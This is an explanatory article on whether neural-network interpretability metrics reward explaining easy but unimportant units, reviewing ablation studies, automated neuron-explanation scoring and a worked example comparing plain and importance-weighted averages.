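# Do interpretability metrics reward explaining the easy, unimportant parts of a network?

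## What do interpretability metrics measure, and what is the complaint against them?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network in terms a person can follow. A network is a long chain of arithmetic whose numerical settings come from training on data, so its designers specify how it learns but not what it learns. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch most relevant here, examines the network's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. One reason for this work, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), is that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but can't verify that it lacks one.

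A large model has too many internal parts for anyone to examine individually, so researchers use metrics to summarise their progress. These metrics measure how good the explanations are, how many parts they cover, and how closely a simplified copy of the model matches the original. Critics object that the metrics rise fastest when researchers explain parts that are easy to describe and that the network hardly needs.

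### The parts that researchers explain

The simplest part is a neuron. It adds up weighted inputs, passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function and produces one number, its activation. An image network applies the same neuron at every position in a picture, and the resulting grid of activations is called a feature map. Transformers, the design behind current language models, also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. This lets a name early in a sentence influence a prediction near its end. A unit is any part that gets its own explanation.

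Neurons often make poor units of analysis because many respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. If the network uses those extra directions, each neuron takes part in many features. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since such neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

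A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the original activations by adding up one direction for each nonzero number. Each number in the list, together with its direction, is called a feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) used SAEs with up to 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were active at a time.

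### Three families of metric

An explanation score measures how well a short description of a unit predicts when the unit is active. The standard procedure comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023). GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a description. Given only that description, it then guessed the neuron's activation at each token (a word or piece of a word), and the score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Paulo and colleagues added tests that need less compute. In detection, a model decides which whole passages would activate the feature; in fuzzing, it decides whether the highlighted tokens in a passage are the right ones. If a neuron is active on full stops, the description "full stops" lets a judge predict its activity almost perfectly, so the score is close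 to 1. Yet the neuron might be signalling that a capital letter comes next, or counting sentences. OpenAI used this example to point out that the method describes a neuron in terms of the input text and leaves out its downstream effects.

Coverage is the proportion of units, inputs or behaviours that have an acceptable explanation. OpenAI produced explanations for all 307,200 neurons of its model GPT-2, and over 1,000 of these explanations scored at least 0.8. If 0.8 is the threshold for "acceptable", coverage was about a third of one per cent. Coverage depends on that threshold and on which units are counted. When Paulo and colleagues ran a 131,000-feature SAE over 10 million tokens of text cut into short passages, about 15% of its features never became active. With longer passages, the inactive share fell to 5%. Excluding inactive features from the count raises coverage even though no more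 features have been explained.

Fidelity measures compare a reconstruction or simplified model with the original, and they need no description in words. One of them, variance explained, is one minus the ratio of an SAE's squared reconstruction error to the squared spread of the activations around their average. To measure another, loss recovered, researchers put the reconstruction into the running model. Suppose a language model's loss, roughly its average surprise at the next token, is 3.0. It rises to 8.0 when researchers delete one layer's activations, and falls to 3.5 when they insert the SAE's reconstruction instead. Deletion raised the loss by 5.0 and the reconstruction removed 4.5 of that increase, so the loss recovered is 90%. This figure depends on the model's output, but it describes a whole layer and doesn't measure how much each feature contributes.

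None of these numbers measures how much a unit matters. Researchers measure that by ablation, which means replacing the unit's activation with zero, its average or its value on another input, running the rest of the network as usual, and measuring what changes. Barez and colleagues define the effect on one input as performance with the unit intact minus performance after the replacement, and average this over the inputs that exercise a behaviour. The size of that average effect is the unit's importance. Importance is always relative to an outcome and a set of inputs, so the full-stop neuron could matter a good deal for punctuation and not at all for arithmetic.

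### One complaint, three claims

Leavitt and Morcos made an early general statement of the complaint in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). They argued that researchers too often assume, without checking, that a property of a single neuron affects what the network does. A companion post, Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020), compared studying easily interpreted neurons to studying a car's exhaust to learn what propels it. The exhaust varies with the car's speed but doesn't move the car.

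People who make this complaint usually conflate three claims, about selection, averaging and weighting, each of which can be true while the others are false.

The selection claim is that researchers choose to study what they expect to be able to explain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the field's choice of simple tasks "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. Barez and colleagues describe a similar habit in publication, where papers often present carefully selected examples and may omit failures and coverage statistics. Leavitt and Morcos add that the selection need not be deliberate, since anyone who inspects visualisations by eye can end up favouring the striking ones. These claims rest on the judgement of people who work in the field rather than on a count of papers.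 Even if researchers did pick only easy units, this would not give a misleading picture of the network if those units also contributed most to its behaviour.

The averaging claim applies even when researchers score every unit. A plain mean weights all units equally, so many easy units can outweigh the few hard ones on which the network depends. For example, the interpretability score in *ScopeSAE* (2026), a method for finding features across a whole model, is the plain mean over 100 features. These are drawn at random from features that have passed filters on how strongly and in how many contexts they activate. The mean is a fair estimate for that filtered pool, but it gives each sampled feature the same weight, whatever its effect on the model.

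However, easily explained units are not always the majority. In GPT-2, the vast majority of OpenAI's explanations scored poorly, so the badly explained neurons largely determined the average. OpenAI did remark that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", which resembles the complaint, but this was an impression of the neurons rather than an ablation result.

A mean score can also hide variation in single units' scores that has nothing to do with their importance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) call explanation scores the main instrument for judging SAE features and test how stable those scores are. For the small language model Pythia-160M, the mean score on the activation-guessing test stayed between 0.567 and 0.705 across four collections of text. But the ten best-scoring features on one general collection of web text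 overlapped with the ten best on another less than expected by chance. A unit may therefore look easy to explain partly because the sampled examples happened to favor it.

The weighting claim is about fidelity metrics, which may involve no choice of units and no averaging of scores. Squared error penalises a miss according to its size in the activations, but a small miss may affect later layers a lot and a large one may not affect them at all. An SAE could therefore explain much of the variance while reproducing a large direction that nothing downstream uses and losing a small one that the output depends on. Van der Ben and colleagues make a similar point when they write that reconstruction error reflects "optimization behavior rather than semantic quality". Their concern is meaning, however, whereas the weighting claim is about causal effect, and a reconstruction could preserve either one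 without the other.

The three claims also need different fixes. Random sampling addresses the selection claim but not the averaging claim, because a team that scored every neuron in a model could still publish a misleading mean. Weighting the mean by importance would fix that but would not change how an SAE's squared error is computed.

### When a plain average misleads

The averaging claim can be made exact. Give every unit a score and an importance, where importance is never negative and is not zero for all of them. The importance-weighted mean score is the sum of importance times score, divided by the sum of importance. Dividing top and bottom by the number of units turns this into the mean of the products over the mean importance. By the definition of covariance, the mean of the products equals mean importance times mean score, plus the covariance of the two. It follows that

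importance-weighted mean score − plain mean score = Cov(importance, score) / mean importance

The covariance between score and importance is positive when more important units tend to score higher, and negative when they tend to score lower. A plain average overstates how well researchers understand the important parts only if the covariance is negative. If it is zero, the plain and importance-weighted averages agree, and if it is positive, the plain average understates that understanding. To establish the averaging claim, a critic therefore has to show that more important units tend to score lower. It is not enough to show that many units are easy to explain or that importance is concentrated in a few units.

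Imagine a network with 1,000 units. Nine hundred are easy to explain, score 0.9 each, and together carry 10% of the total importance. The other hundred are hard to explain, score 0.3 each, and carry 90%, so a hard unit is on average 81 times as important as an easy one. The plain mean score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84, which suggests that people largely understand the network. Weighted by importance, the mean is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36.

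If the scores stay the same but importance is unrelated to them, the hard units, which are a tenth of the total, carry a tenth of the importance. The weighted mean then rises to 0.84, the same as the plain mean. The two means stay equal even if importance is very uneven within each group, for example if 90 of the easy units and 10 of the hard ones carry nearly all of it. If the hard units carry only 1% of the importance, the plain mean understates the weighted mean.

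| Importance carried by the 100 hard units | Plain mean | Weighted mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.48 |
| 10% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.84 | 0.89 | +0.05 |

The gap equals the correlation between importance and score, times the standard deviation of the scores, times the standard deviation of importance divided by its mean. A strong negative correlation therefore does little harm if all the scores are similar or if all the units matter about equally. The gap is so large in the first row of the table because the correlation is perfect and importance is extremely uneven. The kind of noise that van der Ben and colleagues found does not bias the gap if it is unrelated to importance, but it makes the gap harder to estimate from a few hundred features.

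Coverage obeys the same identity, because it is the mean of a score that is 1 for explained units and 0 for the rest. With a threshold of 0.8, coverage in the first row is 90% of the units but 10% of the importance. The identity also applies to selection, if each unit that researchers study has weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. The mean they report then exceeds the mean over all units exactly when they tend to study higher-scoring units. A team that studied 50 of the easy units would report 0.9 for a network whose plain mean is 0.84 and whose weighted mean is 0.36. Variance explained does not reduce to an average of unit scores, and the weighting claim needs separate evidence.

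The example simplifies by dividing a fixed total of importance among the units. Real networks often have redundant pathways, so the effects of ablating units one at a time may not add up to the effect of ablating them together.

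## Are the easiest units to interpret the ones a network depends on?

The averaging claim holds only where important units tend to be harder to explain. Researchers first tested something close to this condition on image classifiers that were small by current standards, mostly between 2018 and 2020, before language models could write descriptions of neurons. Two groups ran nearly the same ablation experiment and drew opposite conclusions. The reason they differed applies to any metric that weights units by importance.

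### Ablating selective units

Without written explanations to score, the researchers needed another number for how readable a unit is. They used class selectivity, an index adapted from neuroscience:

selectivity = (F − R) / (F + R)

F is the unit's mean activation on the class that activates it most, and R is its mean activation across all other classes. Activations in these networks are never negative, so the index runs from 0 to 1. A unit that averages 3 on pictures of cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. A unit that responds only to cats has a selectivity of 1.

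Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, computed this selectivity index for the units of three networks. One classified handwritten digits (MNIST), one sorted small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network sorted photographs into 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They set one unit at a time to zero, or one whole feature map in the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and measured how much the loss on test images changed. If the networks relied most on their selective units, zeroing more selective units should have increased the loss more.

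Morcos and colleagues found little sign that more selective units mattered more. On MNIST, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance, which compares the order of the units on the two measures, was only 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective feature maps tended to matter less. On ImageNet, ablating selective feature maps did no more damage than ablating the others. The selectivity index may undervalue a unit that carries a little information about every class, but the results were similar with mutual information, which gives credit to such units.

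In the CIFAR-10 network, selectivity rose with depth, and ablations did more damage in early layers than in late ones. These two trends would produce a negative correlation between selectivity and ablation damage across the whole network even if selectivity made no difference within any single layer. Morcos and colleagues therefore looked at each layer separately. Early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship.

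If selectivity is used as a proxy for an explanation score, only one of the three networks clearly had the negative relationship that the averaging claim requires. Morcos and colleagues concluded more broadly that methods "based on analyzing highly selective single units" may be misleading. A correlation near zero is enough to support that warning, because selectivity would then be a poor guide to which units are important, but it doesn't show that an average over all units overstates anything.

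In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks*, Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) later found a negative relationship between selectivity and damage in two other ImageNet classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-19. In the first of the late layers they examined, the correlation was −0.43 for AlexNet and −0.32 for VGG-19. In the next layer, it was about −0.1 for both. They tested only the five images in each class that the networks recognised best, so the figures may not carry over to harder images.

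### One unit, two measures of importance

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, accepted the finding about overall performance but disputed the conclusions drawn from it. They ablated single units in AlexNet and ResNet18 and recorded the drop in accuracy both for each class and overall.

The paper's main example is a unit that responds to beds, in a version of AlexNet that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Ablating it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on "youth hostel" and 15 on "bedroom". Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on "waterfall" by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, ablating the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

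Both results hold because every class has the same number of test images, so the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops. The losses on "youth hostel" and "bedroom" add up to 38 points, so they contribute 38/365, or about 0.1 points, to that average. This is roughly half of an overall drop that looks negligible.

In a hypothetical network, ablating one unit lowers accuracy on a single class by 30 points and doesn't affect the other classes, so overall accuracy falls by 0.08 points. Ablating a second unit lowers accuracy on every class by half a point, so overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points. The second unit is about six times as important as the first if importance is measured by the drop in overall accuracy, but the first is sixty times as important as the second if it is measured by the largest drop in any class.

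Zhou and colleagues found that removing a more selective AlexNet unit tended to reduce overall accuracy less, but to reduce accuracy more on the class most affected. Kanda and colleagues saw a similar pattern in 597 selective AlexNet units whose removal improved overall performance. Removing one of these units typically made the network worse on the category that unit responded to most and slightly better on the others.

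Some of the link between selectivity and the largest class drop follows from the method. Setting a unit to zero can't change the output for an image on which the unit was already at zero, so ablating a very selective unit must mainly affect the classes that activate it. The largest of 365 measured drops will also tend to be sizeable by chance. Zhou and colleagues ran a control that helps address this. They rotated a layer's activations at random to get new directions, each a mixture of many units, and ablated those one at a time. The largest class drops were smaller than for the real units, even though chance could inflate both equally.

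A unit's importance therefore depends on which inputs the researcher averages over, and changing them can reverse the relationship between importance and selectivity. The right choice depends on the goal. Overall accuracy works for shrinking a network without making it worse on typical images, but a researcher who used it to study how the network recognises bedrooms would miss the bed unit.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended the class-level approach with a measure closer to what people mean by interpretable. For each of 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another place classifier, they marked the image regions where the unit was most active. They compared these with regions a separate model had labelled with 1,825 visual concepts, such as "snow" or "airplane". The unit's score was its highest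 overlap with any concept, calculated as the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together.

Bau and colleagues found that the four most important units for the class "ski resort" detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The full network distinguished ski resorts from other places with 81.4% accuracy. Removing these four units cut that to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Yet removing those 20 only lowered accuracy over all 365 classes from 53.3% to 52.6%. When the researchers instead kept the 20 units and removed the other 492, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, though the network was nearly useless at the full task. The pattern was similar across the other classes.

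The same study contains the best evidence against the complaint. Bau and colleagues counted how many classes had each unit among their four most important, and found that units with higher counts matched concepts more closely. This appears to conflict with Zhou and colleagues, who used the same kind of overlap score on AlexNet and found that removing better-matched units reduced overall accuracy less. But the two groups measured importance differently. Removing a unit that is in the top four for twenty classes could lower accuracy by a few points on each of them and still barely change the average over 365 classes, especially if removing it slightly helps some of the others. The two groups also studied different networks, so their findings don't settle whether interpretable units matter more or less in general.

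### Training networks to avoid selectivity

An ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit present. It can't show whether the network needed to learn that kind of unit in the first place. It can also miss a property that the network relies on, if several units share it and the others cover for the missing one. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided both problems by changing what networks learned. They added a term to the loss that training tries to minimise:

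loss = classification loss − α × mean selectivity

The mean is over the units in each layer and then over the layers, except the output layer, which has to be selective. When α is negative, selectivity raises the loss, so training pushes selectivity down, and a positive α has the opposite effect.

Leavitt and Morcos cut the mean selectivity of ResNet20, a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, by a factor of about 2.5 without reducing its accuracy. Cutting it by a factor of about 20, to nearly zero, lowered accuracy by around 2%. In ResNet18, which they used on a reduced version of ImageNet, cutting selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%, and at 0.12 accuracy was about the same as at the original 0.35. Raising selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting they tried, and at the strongest settings accuracy fell to about 25%.

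The penalty could in principle shift selectivity from single units to combinations of units, which the index does not measure. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching for the most selective combinations. These also became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where the penalty made little difference.

So these networks could classify images well with far less selectivity than they normally learn, which no ablation of a finished network could have shown. However, interpretability metrics describe the network a researcher has, which was trained without the penalty. That network may well use its selective units, as the bed unit suggests, even if a different network can classify well without them.

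Whether selectivity helps a network also depends on the kind of test image. Meta AI (2020) reported that networks whose neurons were less selective handled blur and noise better but were easier to fool with deliberately altered images.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) investigated why networks learn selectivity if they can do without it. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, a follow-up that Leavitt and Morcos co-wrote, they tracked ResNet-50 as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first pass through the training data, then fell back in all but the last group of layers. Penalising selectivity from the start and throughout training made the network less accurate, though accuracy slowly recovered if the researchers lifted the penalty after the first few passes. Penalising it just as strongly from the second pass onwards had little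 effect. In the trained network, removing the most selective units did less damage than removing units at random, except in the last group of layers, where it did more.

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective units in early and middle layers are mostly left over from the start of training. This supports the critics for those layers, since a readable unit can be a remnant of training rather than part of how the network now works. In the last layers, however, the network depends more on selective units than on other units.

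### Information that a network contains but may not use

Another way to find meaningful units is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a network's activations. Researchers often treat the units that help the probe most as the ones that represent the property. But the survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) cautions that such methods don't by themselves show how much a neuron matters to the model's performance.

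In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) tested whether the units that are easiest to interpret are the ones the network depends on, using four ImageNet classifiers. For a given class, they sorted each layer's units into 16 equal groups by how much more active they were on that class than on others and by how active they were in general. They trained a probe on each group, then ablated the group and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

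The probes did best with groups of units that were either much more or much less active on the target class. Ablating the groups that were less active on the target class did not affect the network's ability to recognise it. Ablating groups that were both selective for the class and highly active did the most damage. In one AlexNet layer, removing such a group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. The pattern was clearest in AlexNet and VGG16, while several other groups also mattered in the other two networks.

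The selectivity index predicted importance so poorly partly because it ignores how active a unit is overall. The index is a ratio, so a unit that averages 3 on its favourite class and 1 elsewhere gets the same value as a unit that averages 0.03 and 0.01. Setting the second unit to zero removes a hundredth as much activity. A ranking by selectivity alone therefore mixes units that contribute strongly with units that are nearly inactive.

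### The sentiment neuron

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network to predict the text of Amazon product reviews and found the best-known readable neuron in a language model, which tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on this neuron classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 neurons. They concluded that this neuron held nearly all the model's information about sentiment.

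Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, reached a different conclusion by leaving the neuron out. They trained classifiers on the model's activations for four sets of reviews, with these accuracies:

| Neurons that the classifier could use | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
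| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment neuron lowered performance by less than one percentage point on three of the datasets and not at all on the fourth. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 neurons, and most of them beat the sentiment neuron on the Stanford data. The neuron summarizes sentiment very well, but the same information is available elsewhere in the network.

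This is a weaker test than the ones on image networks, although later papers often cite it as an ablation result. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron from the input of a new classifier, which could learn to rely on other neurons instead. Their result shows that a classifier trained on the activations can do without the neuron. They didn't remove the neuron from the language model and check whether the model wrote worse reviews, so their result doesn't show whether the model depends on it.

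In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) ablated neurons in running translation models. They trained several models on different data and ranked the neurons in one model by how closely each one's activity matched that of any neuron in the others. Setting the top 50 neurons, about 2.5% of the total, to zero lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points. Setting the bottom 50 to zero lowered it by only 0.5 points.

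Leavitt and Morcos cite this study as evidence that neurons selective for linguistic features matter more than others. The large figures don't show that, because the ranking measures whether a neuron recurs across models, not what it represents. Dalvi and colleagues separately tested neurons that probes had linked to parts of speech or word meanings. Ablating these hurt translation more than ablating the neurons that recurred least, but less than ablating those that recurred most. Still, some of the most important neurons in these models were very simple and easy to interpret. Among those at the top of the recurrence ranking, several tracked a word's position in the sentence, and others responded to conjunctions or punctuation.

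More recent tests in language models also find large effects from a few neurons. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) set the top-ranked neurons in each layer to zero and measured how strongly the model's activations still pointed in a direction associated with an emotion. Zeroing two to four neurons per layer sharply reduced this measure, and zeroing up to 128 reduced it only a little more. The test shows that these neurons matter to an internal signal, but they may not matter as much to the text the model produces.

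*Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) gives an example from a RoBERTa language model adapted to classify emotions. Changing one neuron altered the model's classification of a sentence about a horror-film podcast, but changing that neuron along with two others did not. Neither result tests the averaging claim, because that would also require a score for how easy each neuron is to explain.

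### How far selectivity stands in for interpretability

Class selectivity is a poor substitute for interpretability, which limits what either side of the dispute can claim. A unit that detects vertical edges is very easy to describe, but its class selectivity will be low because vertical edges appear in pictures of almost everything. Edge detectors and other simple pattern detectors are typical of early layers, where Morcos and colleagues found most of their negative correlation, so the important, unselective units there may have been easy to interpret. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features, and that their results might not extend to feature selectivity.

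Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 study by Ukita in which ablating units with a strong preference for edges at a particular angle hurt accuracy more than ablating units with a weak preference. If edge detectors count as easy to interpret, this is some evidence against the complaint that easily interpreted units are unimportant.

The index can also overstate how interpretable a unit is. Because it uses only class labels, a unit can score close to 1 even when no one can say what in the pictures activates it. And with 1,000 classes, nearly every unit in a late layer looks selective. The median in the AlexNet layers that Kanda and colleagues studied was about 0.9. Their example of a non-selective unit scored 0.71, meaning its average response to its top category was about six times its average response to the rest.

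The overlap score that Bau and colleagues used measures interpretability better, because it compares a unit with things people have names for. But it can only identify concepts on its list, and the overlaps are small. They counted a unit as a detector if the overlap was at least 4%, and their airplane unit reached 9%. Even so, a threshold on that unit's activity separated airplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

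In their position paper, Leavitt and Morcos propose a fairer experiment. A researcher would pick a feature such as curves, ablate the neurons selective for it, and check whether accuracy on images with curves falls in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. The researcher would then do the same for directions that represent curves across many neurons. If ablating those directions does more damage, the network relies more on the distributed representation of curves than on any single neuron.

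Sentiment in language models seems to be partly distributed in this way. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that one direction in activation space captures most of the difference between positive and negative text, and that intervening on it changes the models' behaviour. Some of the neurons that feed into this direction are individually readable. An earlier version of the study, *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), describes a neuron in GPT-2 small that seems to respond to "however" and similar phrases when they follow something negative. Researchers who ablated only such neurons could find small effects and conclude that readable units don't matter, even though the direction these neurons contribute to is both readable and important.

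## Does a high explanation score show that a feature matters?

Class selectivity is only a proxy for how easy a unit is to explain. Once language models could write and grade descriptions of units, researchers could test the averaging claim directly by scoring a large sample of units, ablating each one, and checking whether the effect is smaller for higher-scoring units. Several well-known experiments have measured something similar instead, and it isn't obvious which of them bear on the claim.

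### How automated scoring works

To score the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each neuron and then predict the neuron's activations from that description. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations on only about ten passages per neuron. Half of the passages contained some of the neuron's strongest activations, and half were chosen at random.

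The score from this procedure does not depend on how the neuron affects the rest of the network. If someone set all of a neuron's outgoing connections to zero, it would respond to every passage as before and its explanation would keep the same score, but ablating it would now change nothing. Correlation also does not depend on scale, so a neuron that barely activates can score as well as one that activates a thousand times as strongly.

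Detection and fuzzing, two tests from Paulo and colleagues, have the same limit because the judge model only picks out which passages or highlighted tokens fit a description. Paulo and colleagues usually graded a feature on 100 passages that activated it, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 that did not. They estimated that either test would cost under $700 per 100,000 features with Llama 70B as the judge, compared with $3,600 for the cheapest form of simulation.

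The tests sometimes give the same description very different scores. One description, beginning "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, where guessing gives 0.5. The judge could recognise a highlighted "is" as the right sort of word, but it couldn't tell which of the many sentences with such verbs would activate the feature. Across 800 descriptions, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. All three tests check only how well a description matches when a feature is active, so a disconnected feature could pass them.

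### The strongest activations are a small part of a neuron's effect

Explanations are often based on the inputs that activate a unit most. Oikarinen and Weng measured how much of a unit's effect those inputs account for in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024). They zeroed each feature map of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and recorded how much the network's loss and accuracy changed on each ImageNet validation image. On average, the 100 images that activated a unit most, 0.2% of the total, accounted for only 1.5% of its effect. The top tenth accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%.

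One of their examples is a unit that responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. A description that mentions only snow would score well on the strongest activations but miss the rest. So even within a single unit, a score that oversamples strong activations gives extra weight to the part that is easiest to describe.

Oikarinen and Weng addressed this by describing each unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski, fitted to the unit's whole activation range. They then tested descriptions on 10,000 images, using an image-text model as the simulator.

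### Ablation scoring

A description can also be judged by how well the network runs on it. In ablation scoring, which OpenAI introduced alongside simulation, researchers replace a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure the change in the output. Oikarinen and Weng's version is

ablation score = 1 − (loss change with simulated activations) / (loss change with the neuron's average activation)

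where both changes are absolute values, summed over many inputs. A perfect simulation gets 1. A description no more useful than the neuron's average gets 0.

OpenAI used a measure of the difference between output probabilities instead of the loss. According to Oikarinen and Weng, OpenAI found that most explanations scored very close to 0 on randomly chosen text. Their own results for the last group of layers in ResNet-50 were also low:

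| Explanation method | Correlation score | Ablation score | Predicted from correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Linear, from image labels | 0.292 | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Linear, from an image-text model | 0.377 | 0.073 | 0.074 |

The last column is the ablation score predicted from the correlation. If a simulation has correlation r with the real activations, then after the best rescaling its typical error is √(1 − r²) times the error from always guessing the average. If the change in loss is proportional to the error, the ablation score should be about 1 − √(1 − r²). This prediction is almost exact for the two linear methods. It is too low for the older methods, probably in part because correlations vary between neurons and the formula curves upwards, so a few well-described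 neurons raise the average score.

Oikarinen and Weng report a clear quadratic relationship between the two scores, which is what the formula gives when r is small. The low ablation scores are about what one would expect from descriptions that predict activity poorly, so they are weak evidence that descriptions capture when a neuron is active but miss what it does. By the formula, even a correlation of 0.8 would give an ablation score of only 0.4.

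A high ablation score also doesn't mean that a neuron matters. Suppose replacing one neuron with its average changes the loss by 0.01, and replacing it with its simulation changes the loss by 0.005. For a second neuron, the changes are 0.0001 and 0.00005. Both descriptions score 0.5, although the first neuron has a hundred times the effect. Dividing by the size of the effect removes importance from the score. Anyone who has computed ablation scores has therefore already measured each neuron's importance, and could compare it with the explanation scores using almost no extra computation.

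### Do the best explanations pick out neurons that the model uses?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words that fitted each explanation, and the neuron was active on an average of 64% of those sentences. This share is the neuron's sensitivity, or how reliably it responds to what it supposedly detects. The neuron labelled "days of the week", for instance, responded to a sentence about Wednesday but not to one about Thursday. The researchers also searched a large body of text for words that activated each neuron, and the explanations covered only half of those words.

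A description can score high despite such errors because simulation tests so few passages. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as "year 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages contains it is about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost never lower the score.

Huang and colleagues' second test was causal. Suppose a model completes "The year after 2023 is" correctly. Researchers run it again, but give one neuron the activation it had on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001. Huang and colleagues found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the answer to the expected one, so they swapped groups. For each of four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations), they ranked neurons by how highly GPT-4 had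 scored an explanation naming that concept, then swapped larger and larger shares of the neurons, starting from the top.

On most tasks this worked no better than swapping the same number of random neurons. Explanations that mentioned numbers did somewhat better. But a third ranking, based on how closely a neuron's activity tracked the concept in the test sentences, did far better than either. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons in that ranking accounted for 80% of the causal effect.

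Readable neurons can matter, since the neurons that actually tracked a concept had much more influence than random ones. The ranking that identified them did have the advantage of using the test sentences themselves. The descriptions failed to find those neurons. The averaging claim also needs neurons with high-scoring explanations to do worse than random neurons, but they did about as well. The result covers only influence on a few narrow tasks, and a neuron could matter a great deal for something else.

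### Intervention scoring

Some features have a clearer pattern in their effects than in the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues give the example of a feature in Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, that makes the model produce words about reputation. The feature has no simple description in terms of the input, and its detection score was only 0.6.

Intervention scoring is their test for such features. An explainer model sees which next tokens become more likely when researchers strengthen the feature, and writes a description of what the feature promotes. The model under study then continues 30 other prompts by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the feature strengthened. The score is

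intervention score = average of [log P(description | altered text) − log P(description | normal text)]

where a separate language model supplies the probabilities. A feature does well if the altered text makes its description much easier to guess.

In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with lower fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. This correlation can't show whether low-scoring features have larger effects, because Paulo and colleagues held effect size roughly constant. A strong enough intervention makes almost any feature's effect obvious, so they tuned the intervention on each feature until it shifted the model's next-token probabilities by about the same total amount, then compared how easy the effects were to describe. There was also little correlation in the last layer or in early layers, where intervention scores were low throughout.

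The result shows that a low fuzzing or detection score can mean that researchers described the wrong side of a feature. The reputation feature would count as unexplained in a coverage measure based on those tests.

### Features tied to particular tokens

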